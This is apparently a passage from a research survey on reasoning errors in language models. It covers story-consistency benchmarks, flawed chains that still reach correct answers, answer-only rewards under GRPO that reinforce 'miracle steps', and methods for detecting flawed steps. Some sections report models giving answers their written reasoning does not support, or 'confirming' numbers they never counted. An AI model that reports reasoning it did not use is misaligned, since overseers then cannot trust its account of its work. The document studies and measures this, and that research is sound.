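| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% | 54% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | no errors either way | 78% | 59% |

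Each setting had only 20 stories, so some of these percentages are based on very few errors. For Qwen3.5-Plus's 79% drop, the densities imply that the judge counted exactly one error in each set of 20 stories. The density fell only because the story containing the error was about 14,000 words long with ConWriter and about 3,000 without it. DeepSeek's gains are more convincing because, by the same calculation, its total fell from about 10 errors to 1 at the shortest length and from about 16 to 8 at the longest.

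When the developers removed the record of changing facts, DeepSeek's density at 3,000 words rose from 0.13 to 0.75. Removing scene validation raised it to 0.68. Both versions also wrote stories about twice as long as the full system did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either removal. Removing the uncertainty monitor raised the density to 0.55, but this doesn't show that entropy predicts errors, because the monitor uses token probabilities only if the model's provider supplies them and otherwise relies on word variety and punctuation.

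ConWriter's general checks cover largely the same five categories as the judge that scores it, which may help it avoid errors in those categories more than other errors. On the continuation prompts, it used about eight times as many tokens as direct writing with DeepSeek and thirteen times as many with GPT-5.4-nano. With GPT-5, it worked only at 3,000 words. In longer stories, GPT-5 sometimes failed to fix the reported errors, or fixed them but missed the required length.

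Keeping a record doesn't guarantee an improvement. DOME also has a memory, yet it raised Qwen3.5-Plus's density at 3,000 words from 0.17 to 0.85. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, GPT-5 wrote 200 stories with each of several memory systems. The density was 0.185 with the system that stores characters' beliefs separately from the facts, and 0.955 with Mem0, a general-purpose memory for agents. The systems differ in other ways too, so storing beliefs separately may not be the reason for the lower density.

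### Why longer stories can score better

In the ConWriter study, seven of the nine models that wrote directly had a lower error density at 12,000 words than at 3,000. Multiplying the densities by the lengths gives the approximate number of errors in each set of 20 stories.

| Model | Density at 3,000 | Errors | Density at 12,000 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 1.39 | 9 | 0.41 | 10 |
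| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 2 | 0.20 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 10 | 0.66 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 1 | 0.33 | 8 |

None of these models made fewer errors in the longer stories. Error density fell for the first three because the number of errors grew more slowly than the text. The ConWriter paper suggests that differences between models, the small sample and the dilution of a few errors in a longer text could explain this.

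Wan and Chen suggest instead that the judge may not list every contradiction in a very long story. The error density for an early version of their writing system fell by about 40% as the text grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by about 40% again from 50,000 to 100,000. The judge therefore reported less than twice as many errors in a text five times as long. Wan and Chen also note that the released ConStory-Bench code counts how many of the 19 error subtypes occur in a story, so five characters whose eyes change colour count as one error.

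Their solution is to have the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words. By this measure, their system, which also keeps a record of characters, events and unresolved promises, was about as consistent at 100,000 words as at 10,000. But the judge still has to find the earlier passage that each sentence contradicts, and a longer story has more text to search. Planting the same errors in the last 10,000 words of short and long stories, with the contradicted facts near the beginning, would show how many more errors the judge misses in the long ones.

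## How a flawed chain ends in a correct answer

Unlike a story that a judge checks for contradictions, a sum or a maths problem has an answer key. The key gives only the final answer, so a check against it would pass the dinner plan even though the total after the third dinner is wrong.

A model can make a false step and still reach the correct answer in at least five ways. The first four examples below use the dinner prices of 12, 9, 14, 11 and 8 dollars, and the last uses the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100.

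| Route | What the model writes | Why the answer is still right |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned branch | "With pizza (18) instead of soup, the total is 65, which is too much. With soup, it's 54." | The pizza plan costs 63, but the model drops it anyway |
| Later correction | "The first three cost 33. Wait, 35. With the other two, 54." | The model replaces the false total before using it |
| No effect on the answer | "The total is 52, so the plan stays within 60." | The true total, 54, is also within 60 |
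| Second error | "The first three cost 33. Adding 11 gives 46, and adding 8 gives 54." | 33 + 11 is 44, so two slips of 2 dollars cancel |
| Memory or a guess | "There are 50 pairs that each add up to 100, so the sum is 5,050." | Each pair adds up to 101. The chain gives 5,000, but 5,050 is a well-known result |

The text doesn't always show which route the model took. The fourth example would look the same if the model had ignored the 33 and added up the prices again. An error in an abandoned branch can also do harm. If the pizza cost 15 dollars, the plan with pizza would come to exactly 60, and a false total of 62 would make the model reject an acceptable plan. The 54 would still be the right total for the plan with soup, but the model would have chosen soup because of the error.

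### Where the errors in long chains go

Lee and colleagues turned 1,260 chains into graphs to see how often errors reach the answer. Five models wrote the chains while working on competition maths (AIME 2024), multiple-choice science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and debating topics. Each point in a graph is a step no longer than a sentence, and each link runs from a step to a later one that builds on it or comments on it. A judge then marked which reasoning steps were wrong in the maths and science chains.

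In the three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B), 79.6% of the errors had no path to a final answer, 6.0% had a path to a correct answer, and 14.4% had a path to a wrong one. These are averages of six results, one for each combination of model and subject, so the 61 errors that GPT-oss made in maths count as much as the 3,398 that QwQ made in science. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%.

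Of the 1,403 errors that did reach an answer, 489 (35%) reached a correct one. (The paper's figure of 32.8% is again an average of six separate shares.) The question format probably helped, because in science a bad derivation can still lead to the right option. Of GPT-oss's connected errors, 108 of 349 in science led to a correct answer, compared with 2 of 22 in maths. QwQ's results don't fit this explanation, but it had only 25 connected errors in maths.

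In science, 39% of errors from Qwen2.5-32B and 29% from DeepSeek-V3, the two ordinary models, went unused, compared with 75% to 86% for the reasoning models. Reasoning models try and abandon more approaches, so more of their errors can occur in abandoned work, where they do no harm. All these figures count errors rather than chains. One long chain can contain dozens of unused errors, so the 79.6% doesn't show what share of correct answers come with a flawed chain.

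The graphs also contain mistakes, because Gemini models drew them. Lee and colleagues compared them with graphs that people had drawn from scratch, using the F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds everything it should and nothing else. The models scored 0.865 for labelling the steps but only 0.646 for the links. The scores were higher, at 0.909 and 0.869, for 30 chains where the comparison was with a model's graph that a person had edited, but an editor may leave a doubtful link in place. People also checked 153 of the steps marked as errors and judged 94 clearly wrong, 29 somewhat wrong and 30 not wrong.

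Missing links matter most here, because they make an error look unused. Lee and colleagues therefore read 30 of the unused errors themselves:

| Why the error was unused | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model switched to another approach | 12 |
| The model corrected the step | 10 |
| The model rejected the assumption behind it | 3 |
| The step was irrelevant to the problem | 2 |
| The graph lacked a link | 3 |

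The three rejected assumptions may not be mistakes, since a proof by contradiction has to contain false statements. But there were only three missing links in 30, so the main result looks sound. When GPT-5.1 redrew DeepSeek-R1's maths graphs, the share of errors that went unused stayed at about 90%, but the split among the remaining errors changed. The share feeding a correct answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the share leading to a wrong one fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The graphs are therefore good evidence that most errors in these chains go unused, but weak evidence about the effects of the rest.

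Models often corrected themselves along the way. They checked a recent step about 19 times per chain and re-checked a finished answer about 6 times. When a model explicitly replaced a step, the original was correct 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time. So the models often replaced correct steps, but they removed more errors than they introduced.

### Does a model use the values it writes?

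A link in these graphs means that one step appears to follow from another, but the model may have computed the later step from something else. Lee and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B by hiding one step from the model's attention and measuring how much the probabilities of the words in a later step changed. This measure predicted the graphs' links no better than linking each step to the ones just before it. Annotation errors explained only 7 of 30 strong effects between steps that the graphs did not link.

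Hiding a step is a crude test, because the same number often appears elsewhere in the chain, where the model can read it. Replacing a value and seeing what follows is more informative. Zhu and colleagues did this with their small multiplication model, which often calculated with the altered value. They also trained it on a second task, finding the path with the largest sum from the top left to the bottom right of a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The model works through the grid, adding each cell's number to the larger of the totals above it and to its left.

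In this task, a model can take an altered value into account and still correctly produce the same total. Suppose a cell contains 5 and the totals above and to the left are 12 and 9. The rule adds 5 to the larger total, giving 17. If an experimenter changes the 9 to a 3, the result should still be 17. Zhu and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the model's output with what a program would produce from the altered chain. By that standard, the model used the altered values more reliably on the grids than in multiplication.

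When the model failed at multiplication, the most common reason was its shortcut for factors of 0 or 1. For example, after the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 in 7967 × 1, the model correctly changed the next digit but still gave the product as 7967. So a model can use a written value in one line and ignore it in the next. Other failures included adding partial products wrongly or miscopying them into the final sum.

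The original and altered chains differ in only one number, so changing that number must have caused the change in the output. This is the cleanest causal test of a written value considered here. But the researchers had trained the model on chains in which every number has a fixed role and earlier lines are never questioned, so the result may not apply to chains that models write freely.

### What happens to planted errors

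Reasoning models often question earlier lines. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct chains from nine open-weight models and cut each chain off after roughly 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. They disturbed the chain at that point, had the same model continue it eight times, and counted the model as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

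There were seven kinds of disturbance. Two were meant to be harmless: a correct step by another model and a paraphrase of the whole chain so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic.

One problem asks for a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of it gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. If the original is $N$, then $500 + N = 9N - 12$, so $N = 64$. The researchers inserted the claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. That would mean $9N = 490 + N$, so $N$ would be 61.25, which isn't a whole number. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, replied "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem.

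Most models recovered from nearly every disturbance. They did somewhat worse when the disturbance came early, and the smallest model did worst. At the 30% mark, the three models in the table below had very different robustness scores. The researchers also had each of these three models continue the other two models' disturbed chains.

| Who continued the chain | Started by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Started by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Started by QwQ-32B |
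|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

The scores vary a lot between rows but hardly at all between columns, so recovery depended on which model continued the chain and very little on which model started it.

The researchers see expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", as a central part of recovery. In undisturbed chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. That share jumped after most disturbances and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead lowered it to about 7% and caused the most consistent loss of accuracy.

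That is suggestive, but a paraphrase changes much more than the amount of doubt. A more direct test, which added "Wait" right after the disturbance in logic problems, gave a weaker result. Robustness rose by 7 to 21 percentage points for unrelated openings, but by only about half a point to one point for wrong steps and invented facts, where most models already recovered and there was little room for improvement. Still, the test gives little support to the idea that a word of doubt is what lets a chain recover from a false step.

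Recovery also made the chains longer. After an invented fact, eight of the nine models wrote chains 11% to 66% longer than their originals. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote almost five times as much, but it also did so after a correct step written by another model, so the error can't have been the reason.

This design shows that a false statement in a chain usually isn't enough to make the answer wrong, at least on problems that all nine models could already solve. That doesn't imply that the models ignore their chains, because the problem and the earlier correct steps were still in the context, and a model that writes "that's not right" is evidently responding to the false line. The scores cover only final answers, so they don't distinguish corrections a model writes out from ones it makes without stating them.

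A model may notice planted errors more easily than its own, because another model wrote them, often in a different style, and they contradict what comes before. When a model makes its own mistake, it has just treated the false step as the best way to continue. Self-conditioning didn't affect the reasoning models in the running-sum test, which fits these results, but the wrong sums in that test were also artificial.

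### Counts that don't come from counting

In the multiplication test, the chain mostly determined the answer, but it often doesn't in the counting task that Dai and Fan (2026) describe in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. The prompt repeats one symbol ("a, a, a, a"), and the model has to say how many there are. They tested 205 models and recorded the length beyond which each usually miscounted. The median was 50 symbols, and the best model reached 627.

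They then read the visible reasoning of models that write a chain before answering, covering all 697 chains in their sample that ended in a wrong count and 305 correct ones near or above the model's limit. In 434 of the wrong cases (62%), the answer didn't follow from the chain. Some chains described a method without carrying it out, some contradicted the answer, and some gave a number before any counting and then "confirmed" it.

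Correct answers could be just as disconnected from the chain. Of 80 correct answers above the model's limit, 30 had no actual count in the chain. One model with a limit of 132 stopped counting at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was the correct number of symbols.

The figure of 434 also includes chains that broke off before finishing. An unfinished chain doesn't mean that the answer came from somewhere else. In a finer classification of the same 697 chains, the answer was unconnected to the chain from the start in only 104. The others fail in more ordinary ways. In 125, for example, the model counted out a list of its own and stopped at a round number, and in 95 it counted in groups and got the size of the last group wrong.

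Reading a chain can show that the answer doesn't follow from it, but not where the answer came from. Some companies display only a summary of the reasoning, so the missing count may be in the hidden full version. Some of the 80 correct answers may also be lucky guesses.

Dai and Fan have better causal evidence from 77 models that let users switch reasoning off. If the chain did the counting, models should count much further with reasoning on. The median change in how far they counted was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Seven models counted more than 50% further, so the chain helped some models. Sixteen models ran out of tokens before they miscounted, but allowing them four times as many moved the median by only one symbol.

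But counting identical symbols is an unusual task because a note such as "50 so far" doesn't show which symbol was the fiftieth. The lines of a running total are all different, so a model can find its place again. Claude Sonnet 5 could count only 89 symbols but kept a running total through at least 320 updates.

Dai and Fan gave the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B a short history of objects changing places. They then replaced the model's internal state for the last swap with the state from a different history, leaving the text unchanged. When the model answered immediately, this moved its answers towards the other history in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% after a control edit. When the model could reason first, it went back over the written history and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases. Its reasoning could correct the answer because the text contained the information it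 needed. The counting results therefore don't show that written reasoning generally has no effect on the answer.

### Miracle steps

Competition problems lie in between, because a model can derive the answer step by step but may also have seen the problem during training. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where a model reached the correct answer through an unsound solution. The researchers had trained the model, which was based on Qwen3-4B, with rewards for correct final answers only. Four people examined its solutions to problems from four maths benchmarks and sorted the flaws into six types.

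| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | "cancels" the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | tests 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle step | writes the right result after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
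| Irrelevant error | finds $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x\rvert$ | 15 |

More than half of these cases (73 of 131) are neglected preconditions, overgeneralisations or unverified assumptions. In the examples given for those types, the model's statements are all true and only the justification is missing. A teacher marking a proof would deduct points for that, but someone checking only for false claims might find nothing wrong. Rates of "flawed" solutions therefore depend heavily on whether a study counts gaps as well as false steps.

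One solution contains three of the types. The problem asks for all pairs of functions $f$ and $g$ on the positive integers that satisfy a certain equation, and the only such pair is $f(n) = n$ with $g(n) = 1$. The model tries two other pairs, which fail. It then writes that it will take a different approach, and gives the correct pair without deriving it. It checks this pair only for $n = 1$. When it tries to show that no other pair works, it treats applying $f$ twice as squaring, and gets $n^2 + 1 = n + 1$. This isn't true for every $n$, so by the model's own working its pair would be wrong, but it still concludes that the pair is the only solution.

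To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% when the flaw was a miracle step and 63% when it was of another type.

On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a list of 64 random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The measured rates are far higher, so the model clearly had some information about the answers. Mang and colleagues think memorisation is a likely reason, because these problems are hard for a model of this size and most of their answers are hard to guess. They describe the link to memorisation as a correlation. The model could also have worked out part of an answer internally, which would narrow the options without any memory of the problem.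 Repeating the test with problems written after the model's training would help separate the two explanations.

Stronger models made such mistakes too. The researchers picked 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound solution. Among the solutions that reached the correct answer, 4 of 29 were flawed for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary problems, since the researchers chose ones likely to produce flawed solutions. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

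### What a reward for the answer teaches

A program can check a final answer almost instantly, which is one reason developers reward reasoning models for correct answers. A flawed chain that ends in a correct answer can therefore earn the full reward. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and four reach the right answer, one of them through a flawed chain. A common training method called GRPO gives each correct answer a score of 1 and each wrong one a score of -1, then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. The average here is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so all four correct solutions get +1, including the flawed one, and training makes all four more likely. A solution that was sound until a slip in the last line gets -1, the same score as one that makes no sense at all.

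Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, put this into a formula. (Ye here is Chenlu Ye, who was not involved in *LongProc*.) Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model reasons soundly, and $\epsilon$ the probability that an unsound chain still ends in the right answer. If sound reasoning always succeeds and a correct answer earns 1, the average reward is

$$\alpha + \epsilon(1 - \alpha).$$

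With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the average reward is 0.68, and about 12% of the correct answers have a flawed chain. If training makes the model better at guessing and raises $\epsilon$ to 0.45, the reward rises to 0.78 although the reasoning is no sounder, and the flawed share of correct answers almost doubles, to 23%. The reward would also reach 0.78 if sounder reasoning raised $\alpha$ to 0.725 while $\epsilon$ stayed at 0.2.

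The harm arises because training can raise $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ were fixed, the model could raise its reward only by reasoning soundly more often, so the two aims would agree. How much training raises $\epsilon$ presumably depends on the problems, since some answers, such as small whole numbers, are easy to guess. In Ye and colleagues' example, a puzzle asks for the smallest number of weighings needed to find a fake among four coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model weighs the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins, which wouldn't balance even if all the coins were real. Everything it deduces from that weighing is unsupported, but its answer, 2, is correct.

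Among 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Claude judged that 26.28% of those with correct answers contained flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues tried to keep such solutions out of training by having another model score every step and using only the correct-answer solutions with the best average scores. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct-answer solutions removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with 50% if half were discarded at random, so the scores helped only modestly. By these figures, about 18% of the remaining solutions were still flawed.

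### Rewarding the solution as well

Mang and colleagues changed the reward. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric, a list of things that any sound solution must do, such as checking that a divisor isn't zero or showing how each step follows from the last. A small model learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 based on the rubric. The researchers used this score as the reward to train a second copy of Qwen3-4B and kept the other settings the same.

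The table compares the two models' correct answers with flawed solutions, as sorted by Gemini.

| Type of flaw | Reward for the answer | Rubric reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 | -71% |
| Neglected precondition | 232 | 113 | -51% |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 | -22% |
| Irrelevant error | 67 | 118 | +76% |

Irrelevant errors became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute this to the rubric-trained model's longer solutions, which leave more room for small slips. If that is right, some of the increase is a good sign, because a model that jumps to the answer writes no steps that could contain a slip.

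Rubric training also improved accuracy. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The model trained on answers alone got at least one correct answer on 57.9% of the problems, and the rubric-trained model on 83.9%. The figures were 26.7% and 62.6% when counting only correct solutions that Gemini also rated as sound. The rubric-trained model was ahead on all four benchmarks, whatever the number of attempts.

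A problem counts as solved if one of 1,024 attempts succeeds, so a user who asks once won't see gains of that size. The judge, Gemini, agreed well with human experts (an F1 score of 0.90), but with this many attempts, wrongly approving even a few flawed solutions in a thousand would make some problems count as soundly solved when they weren't. This affects both models, so it casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the improvement.

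Gemini wrote the rubrics, provided the scores from which the small model learned, and judged the results. The researchers compared its judgements with those of human experts and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. They didn't test a reward based on Gemini's own scores without rubrics, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the rubrics and how much from learning from a stronger model. Among solutions with correct answers that received the full 10 points on the rubric, 17.6% still had flawed reasoning, so even this reward reinforces some flawed chains.

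The counts show that a rubric reward leads to fewer miracle steps than a reward for the answer. Because they compare only two trained models, they do not show whether rewarding answers made miracle steps more common than before training. The formula predicts that it can, and measuring the flawed share of correct answers at several points during training would show whether it does.

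## How to detect a flawed chain behind a correct answer

A flawed chain that reaches a correct answer will always pass a check that compares only the final answer with an answer key, however careful the check is.

A method has to look at the steps to find the wrong total of 33 after dinner three. The table shows what four kinds of method need and how each, if it worked, would treat the 33.

| Method | What it needs | What it does with the 33 |
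|---|---|---|
| Replay in a program | exact rules, and a way to translate each sentence into them | computes 21 + 14 = 35 and reports a mismatch |
| Process reward model | a model trained on labelled steps | gives the step a low score |
| Judge | a capable language model and a definition of an error | names dinner three as the first error step |
| Information gain | the correct answer, and a model trained to predict it from unfinished chains | measures whether the step made 54 easier to predict |

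### Replaying the steps in a program

If a task has exact rules, a program can carry out the steps and compare its results with the model's, as one did for the swap puzzles. Steps written in ordinary prose are harder to check, because the checker first has to turn a phrase like "that brings us to 33" into "total = 33".

*ARBOR* (Huihan Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this translation and an ordinary program for the rest. The language model labels each step with one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis or rejecting one. It also rewrites the step's content in a fixed notation, so "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same statement.

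The program then builds a tree. Each node holds an intermediate result and everything the chain established on the way to it, and each hypothesis opens a new branch. For each step, the program finds the node it builds on and tests whether the step follows from that node and the rules. The program also checks whether a branch can still lead to a correct solution.

The tree matters because some errors can't be detected by reading only the sentence that contains them. In one published chain, the language model split a logic puzzle into two cases at step 66, then contradicted the first case's assumption at step 90. A process reward model passed step 90 and flagged step 112, where the language model correctly rejected that case.

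Four researchers reviewed steps that different methods had flagged. For unsupported deductions, the category closest to a false step, they confirmed 78% of ARBOR's flags but only 9% of the reward model's. ARBOR had also flagged 80% of all the errors they confirmed, compared with 9% for the reward model. These shares exclude errors that every method missed. The comparison favored ARBOR, which had the rules of each task and could compute which answers were correct. The reward model has 7 billion parameters and was built for mathematics, whereas the test used logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning tasks. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence about process reward models in general.

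Because the tree records which steps each answer depends on, it can also show whether an error was one of them. In chains by Qwen3-8B, most wrong answers depended on derivations that the rules didn't permit, but few correct ones did. This agrees with the earlier graph analysis, in which most errors went unused. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of the invalid derivations.

Li and colleagues tuned and validated the translation only on the Qwen3 family, where it was at least 89% accurate on each task. Their method also works only on finite tasks with checkable answers, so it can't yet handle open-ended proofs or everyday work by agents.

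*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant for a wider range of text. A language model lists the premises of each step, then translates the premises and the step into formulas. The solver Z3, which determines whether a set of formulas can all be true, then tests whether the step follows from its premises. For dinner three, Z3 could search for a case in which the old total is 21, the price is 14 and the new total isn't 33. Such a case exists, so 33 doesn't follow.

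A separate web search checks facts. In one of the paper's examples, a chain says the Hubble telescope was launched in 1992 and subtracts 1992 from 2025 to find how long ago that was. The telescope was launched in 1990, but the subtraction follows from the premise, so only the search can catch the mistake. The translation is again the weak point, because the solver's answer is reliable only for the formula it receives, and the language model may write the wrong one.

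### Scoring each step with a trained model

A process reward model reads a problem and part of a solution and scores each step, while an outcome reward model predicts only whether the final answer will be right. Training a process reward model requires many labelled steps, and labelling them by hand is slow and expensive. For the PRM800K dataset, people read solutions by a version of GPT-4 and marked each step as correct, wrong or neutral.

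Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, avoids human labels. From a given step, a model completes the solution $N$ times, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the correct answer:

$$\text{score}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}_j = \text{correct answer}].$$

This method has the same weakness as checking the final answer. Reasoning models recovered from nearly every false step that von Recum and colleagues inserted into the models' chains. If all eight completions after the false 33 still end in 54, that step gets a perfect score.

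Scores based on outcomes can also mark correct steps as wrong. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) had GPT-4 solve school maths problems with every multiplication done incorrectly and everything else done correctly. They then selected solutions so that all the wrong answers involved both multiplication and subtraction, and none of the right ones involved either. An outcome reward model trained on these solutions gave subtraction an average score of 0.013, even though every subtraction was correct, because it had learned to associate subtraction with wrong answers.

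### How much a step reveals about the answer

Ton and colleagues propose a different measure. They start from the idea that a correct step should make the correct answer easier to predict. Let $Y$ be that answer and $X_j$ the chain up to and including step $j$. The information gain of step $j$ is

$$I(Y; X_j \mid X_{j-1}) = \mathbb{E}[\log p(Y \mid X_j)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(Y \mid X_{j-1})],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many problems. To estimate the probabilities, the researchers train a second model, the supervisor, to predict the correct answer from an unfinished chain. For a single chain, they use the same difference without the averages.

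Suppose the supervisor assigns 54 a probability of 0.2 before dinner three. If the next line raises this to 0.4, the gain is $\ln(0.4/0.2) \approx 0.69$. If the probability stays at 0.2, the gain is zero, and if it falls to 0.1, the gain is -0.69. A program can flag every step whose gain is below some threshold.

In one test, Llama-3-8B had to calculate $3x$, $2y$ and $3x + 2y$ for numbers below 100,000. It got the first step right 80% of the time, the second 98% and the third 42%. The measure's average gains for these steps were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, so it correctly identified the addition as the weakest step. An outcome reward model gave all three steps the same score, apparently because it could predict failure from $x$ and $y$ alone.

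The results on PRM800K were less clear. The average gain was 0.168 for steps that people had marked correct, 0.058 for wrong steps and -0.011 for neutral ones, so wrong steps were more informative than neutral ones. On a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, the method flagged 84% of the wrong steps but also 37% of the correct ones. At that rate, a ten-step solution with one mistake would produce about three false alarms.

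Ton and colleagues also counted how often a chain had a wrong step and a correct answer. In the Llama test this happened in 1.2% of samples, which they consider too rare to matter much for their method. Only 42% of the sums were right, so these cases make up about 3% of the correct answers. The task also makes such cases unlikely, because a wrong value for $3x$ makes the sum wrong unless the model ignores that value or makes a second error that cancels the first. The rate could be much higher on tasks where a wrong step is less likely to change the answer.

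The method is expected to assign no gain to a wrong step even when the final answer is right, but the formula suggests an exception. When a model writes "so the sum is 5,050" after a derivation that gives 5,000, the supervisor can read the answer from that line, so the gain is large. The method should therefore be particularly bad at catching miracle steps like this one. A low gain doesn't prove an error either, because a correct double-check may give the supervisor no new information.

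### Twenty-four flawed solutions

The remaining method is to ask a strong language model to find the first wrong step. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested this on errors that models had made themselves. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 83 had a wrong answer, 130 had a correct answer and no error, and 24 had a correct answer and at least one false step. About 16% of the correct answers therefore came with a false step.

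Most of these errors had little to do with the conclusion.

| How the error related to the conclusion | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It was in an exploratory branch, or the model repaired it | 8 | says that a quantity is one, then works out that it is $d$ |
| It concerned a claim that the question didn't require | 7 | misdescribes a wave's phase when the question is about its amplitude |
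| It was a slip that left the answer unchanged | 7 | includes the same wrong factor in two terms, where it cancels |
| The argument for the answer failed | 2 | confuses two properties of a violin that change in the same direction |

In the violin problem, a mute adds mass to the bridge, and the model had to say whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. It answered "down" because an amplitude goes down. The frequency also goes down, so the answer was right by luck. Only two solutions, about 1% of the correct answers, were right by luck in this way.

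Yeadon and colleagues counted any false statement as an error, even if the model later corrected it. Unlike the miracle-step study, they didn't count missing justifications.

Labelling the errors was difficult. Physicists read 174 of the solutions, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 separately debated the full set. For solutions labelled both ways, the labels matched on whether the answer was correct in 95.6% of cases and on whether the solution contained an error in 79.3%. When both labels included a first error step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices. In a pilot study, pairs of human annotators had agreed on the exact step in 43.4% of cases.

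The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. These decisions set the label for 42 of the 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 with a correct answer and an error, so the evidence on flawed chains with correct answers depends heavily on one person's judgement. The labellers also knew the right answers, which may have made them less suspicious of solutions that reached them. Some of the 130 "clean" solutions may therefore contain unnoticed errors.

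### What a trusted answer adds

Eight language models then judged the solutions, first without a reference answer and then with one labeled in the prompt as known to be correct. The prompt also included a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

Yeadon and colleagues measured performance mainly by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags (its recall) and the share of clean solutions that it passes. Recall alone isn't enough, because a judge that flags everything has perfect recall but a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as one that flags at random. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but also 92% of the clean ones.

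The trusted answer raised average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. This is weak evidence that judges checked reasoning better, because nearly all the extra errors they caught were in solutions with wrong answers. Recall rose by 0.299 on those solutions and fell by 0.083 on the 24 with correct answers.

A detector can get a good score while missing every flawed chain behind a correct answer. One example is a program that ignores the reasoning and flags a solution exactly when its final answer differs from the trusted one.

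| Solutions | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, no error | 130 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 83 | 83 |
| Correct answer, with an error | 24 | 0 |

The program flags 83 of the 107 flawed solutions, or 77.6%, and passes all 130 clean ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{0.776 + 1}{2} = 0.888.$$

This score is higher than both the average for judges that had the trusted answer and the best score from a judge without it (0.844, by Claude Fable 5). Yet the program finds none of the 24 errors behind correct answers. Finding all of them would add only 0.112 to its score, because fewer than a quarter of the flawed solutions reach a correct answer.

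Leaving out the solutions with wrong answers gives a better test of whether judges can do what the program can't. On the remaining 154, the judges were only slightly better than chance at telling flawed solutions from clean ones, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.586 without the trusted answer and 0.597 with it. When given the trusted answer, they accepted more flawed solutions and more clean ones.

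The change of -0.083 is uncertain because it comes from only 24 solutions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from -0.196 to +0.030, so the trusted answer may have hurt, or it may have helped a little. The interval rules out a gain close to the one for wrong answers. It accounts for the small sample of questions, but not for labeling mistakes or for how other judges might behave.

A judge can also detect that a solution contains an error without locating it. The judges named the exact first error step in 26% of the flawed solutions when they didn't have the answer and in 38% when they did. Flags on steps after the first error also rose, from 21% to 35%, and account for part of the extra recall. A judge that starts from a wrong conclusion and works backwards would produce this pattern, though the experiment doesn't show that the judges did so.

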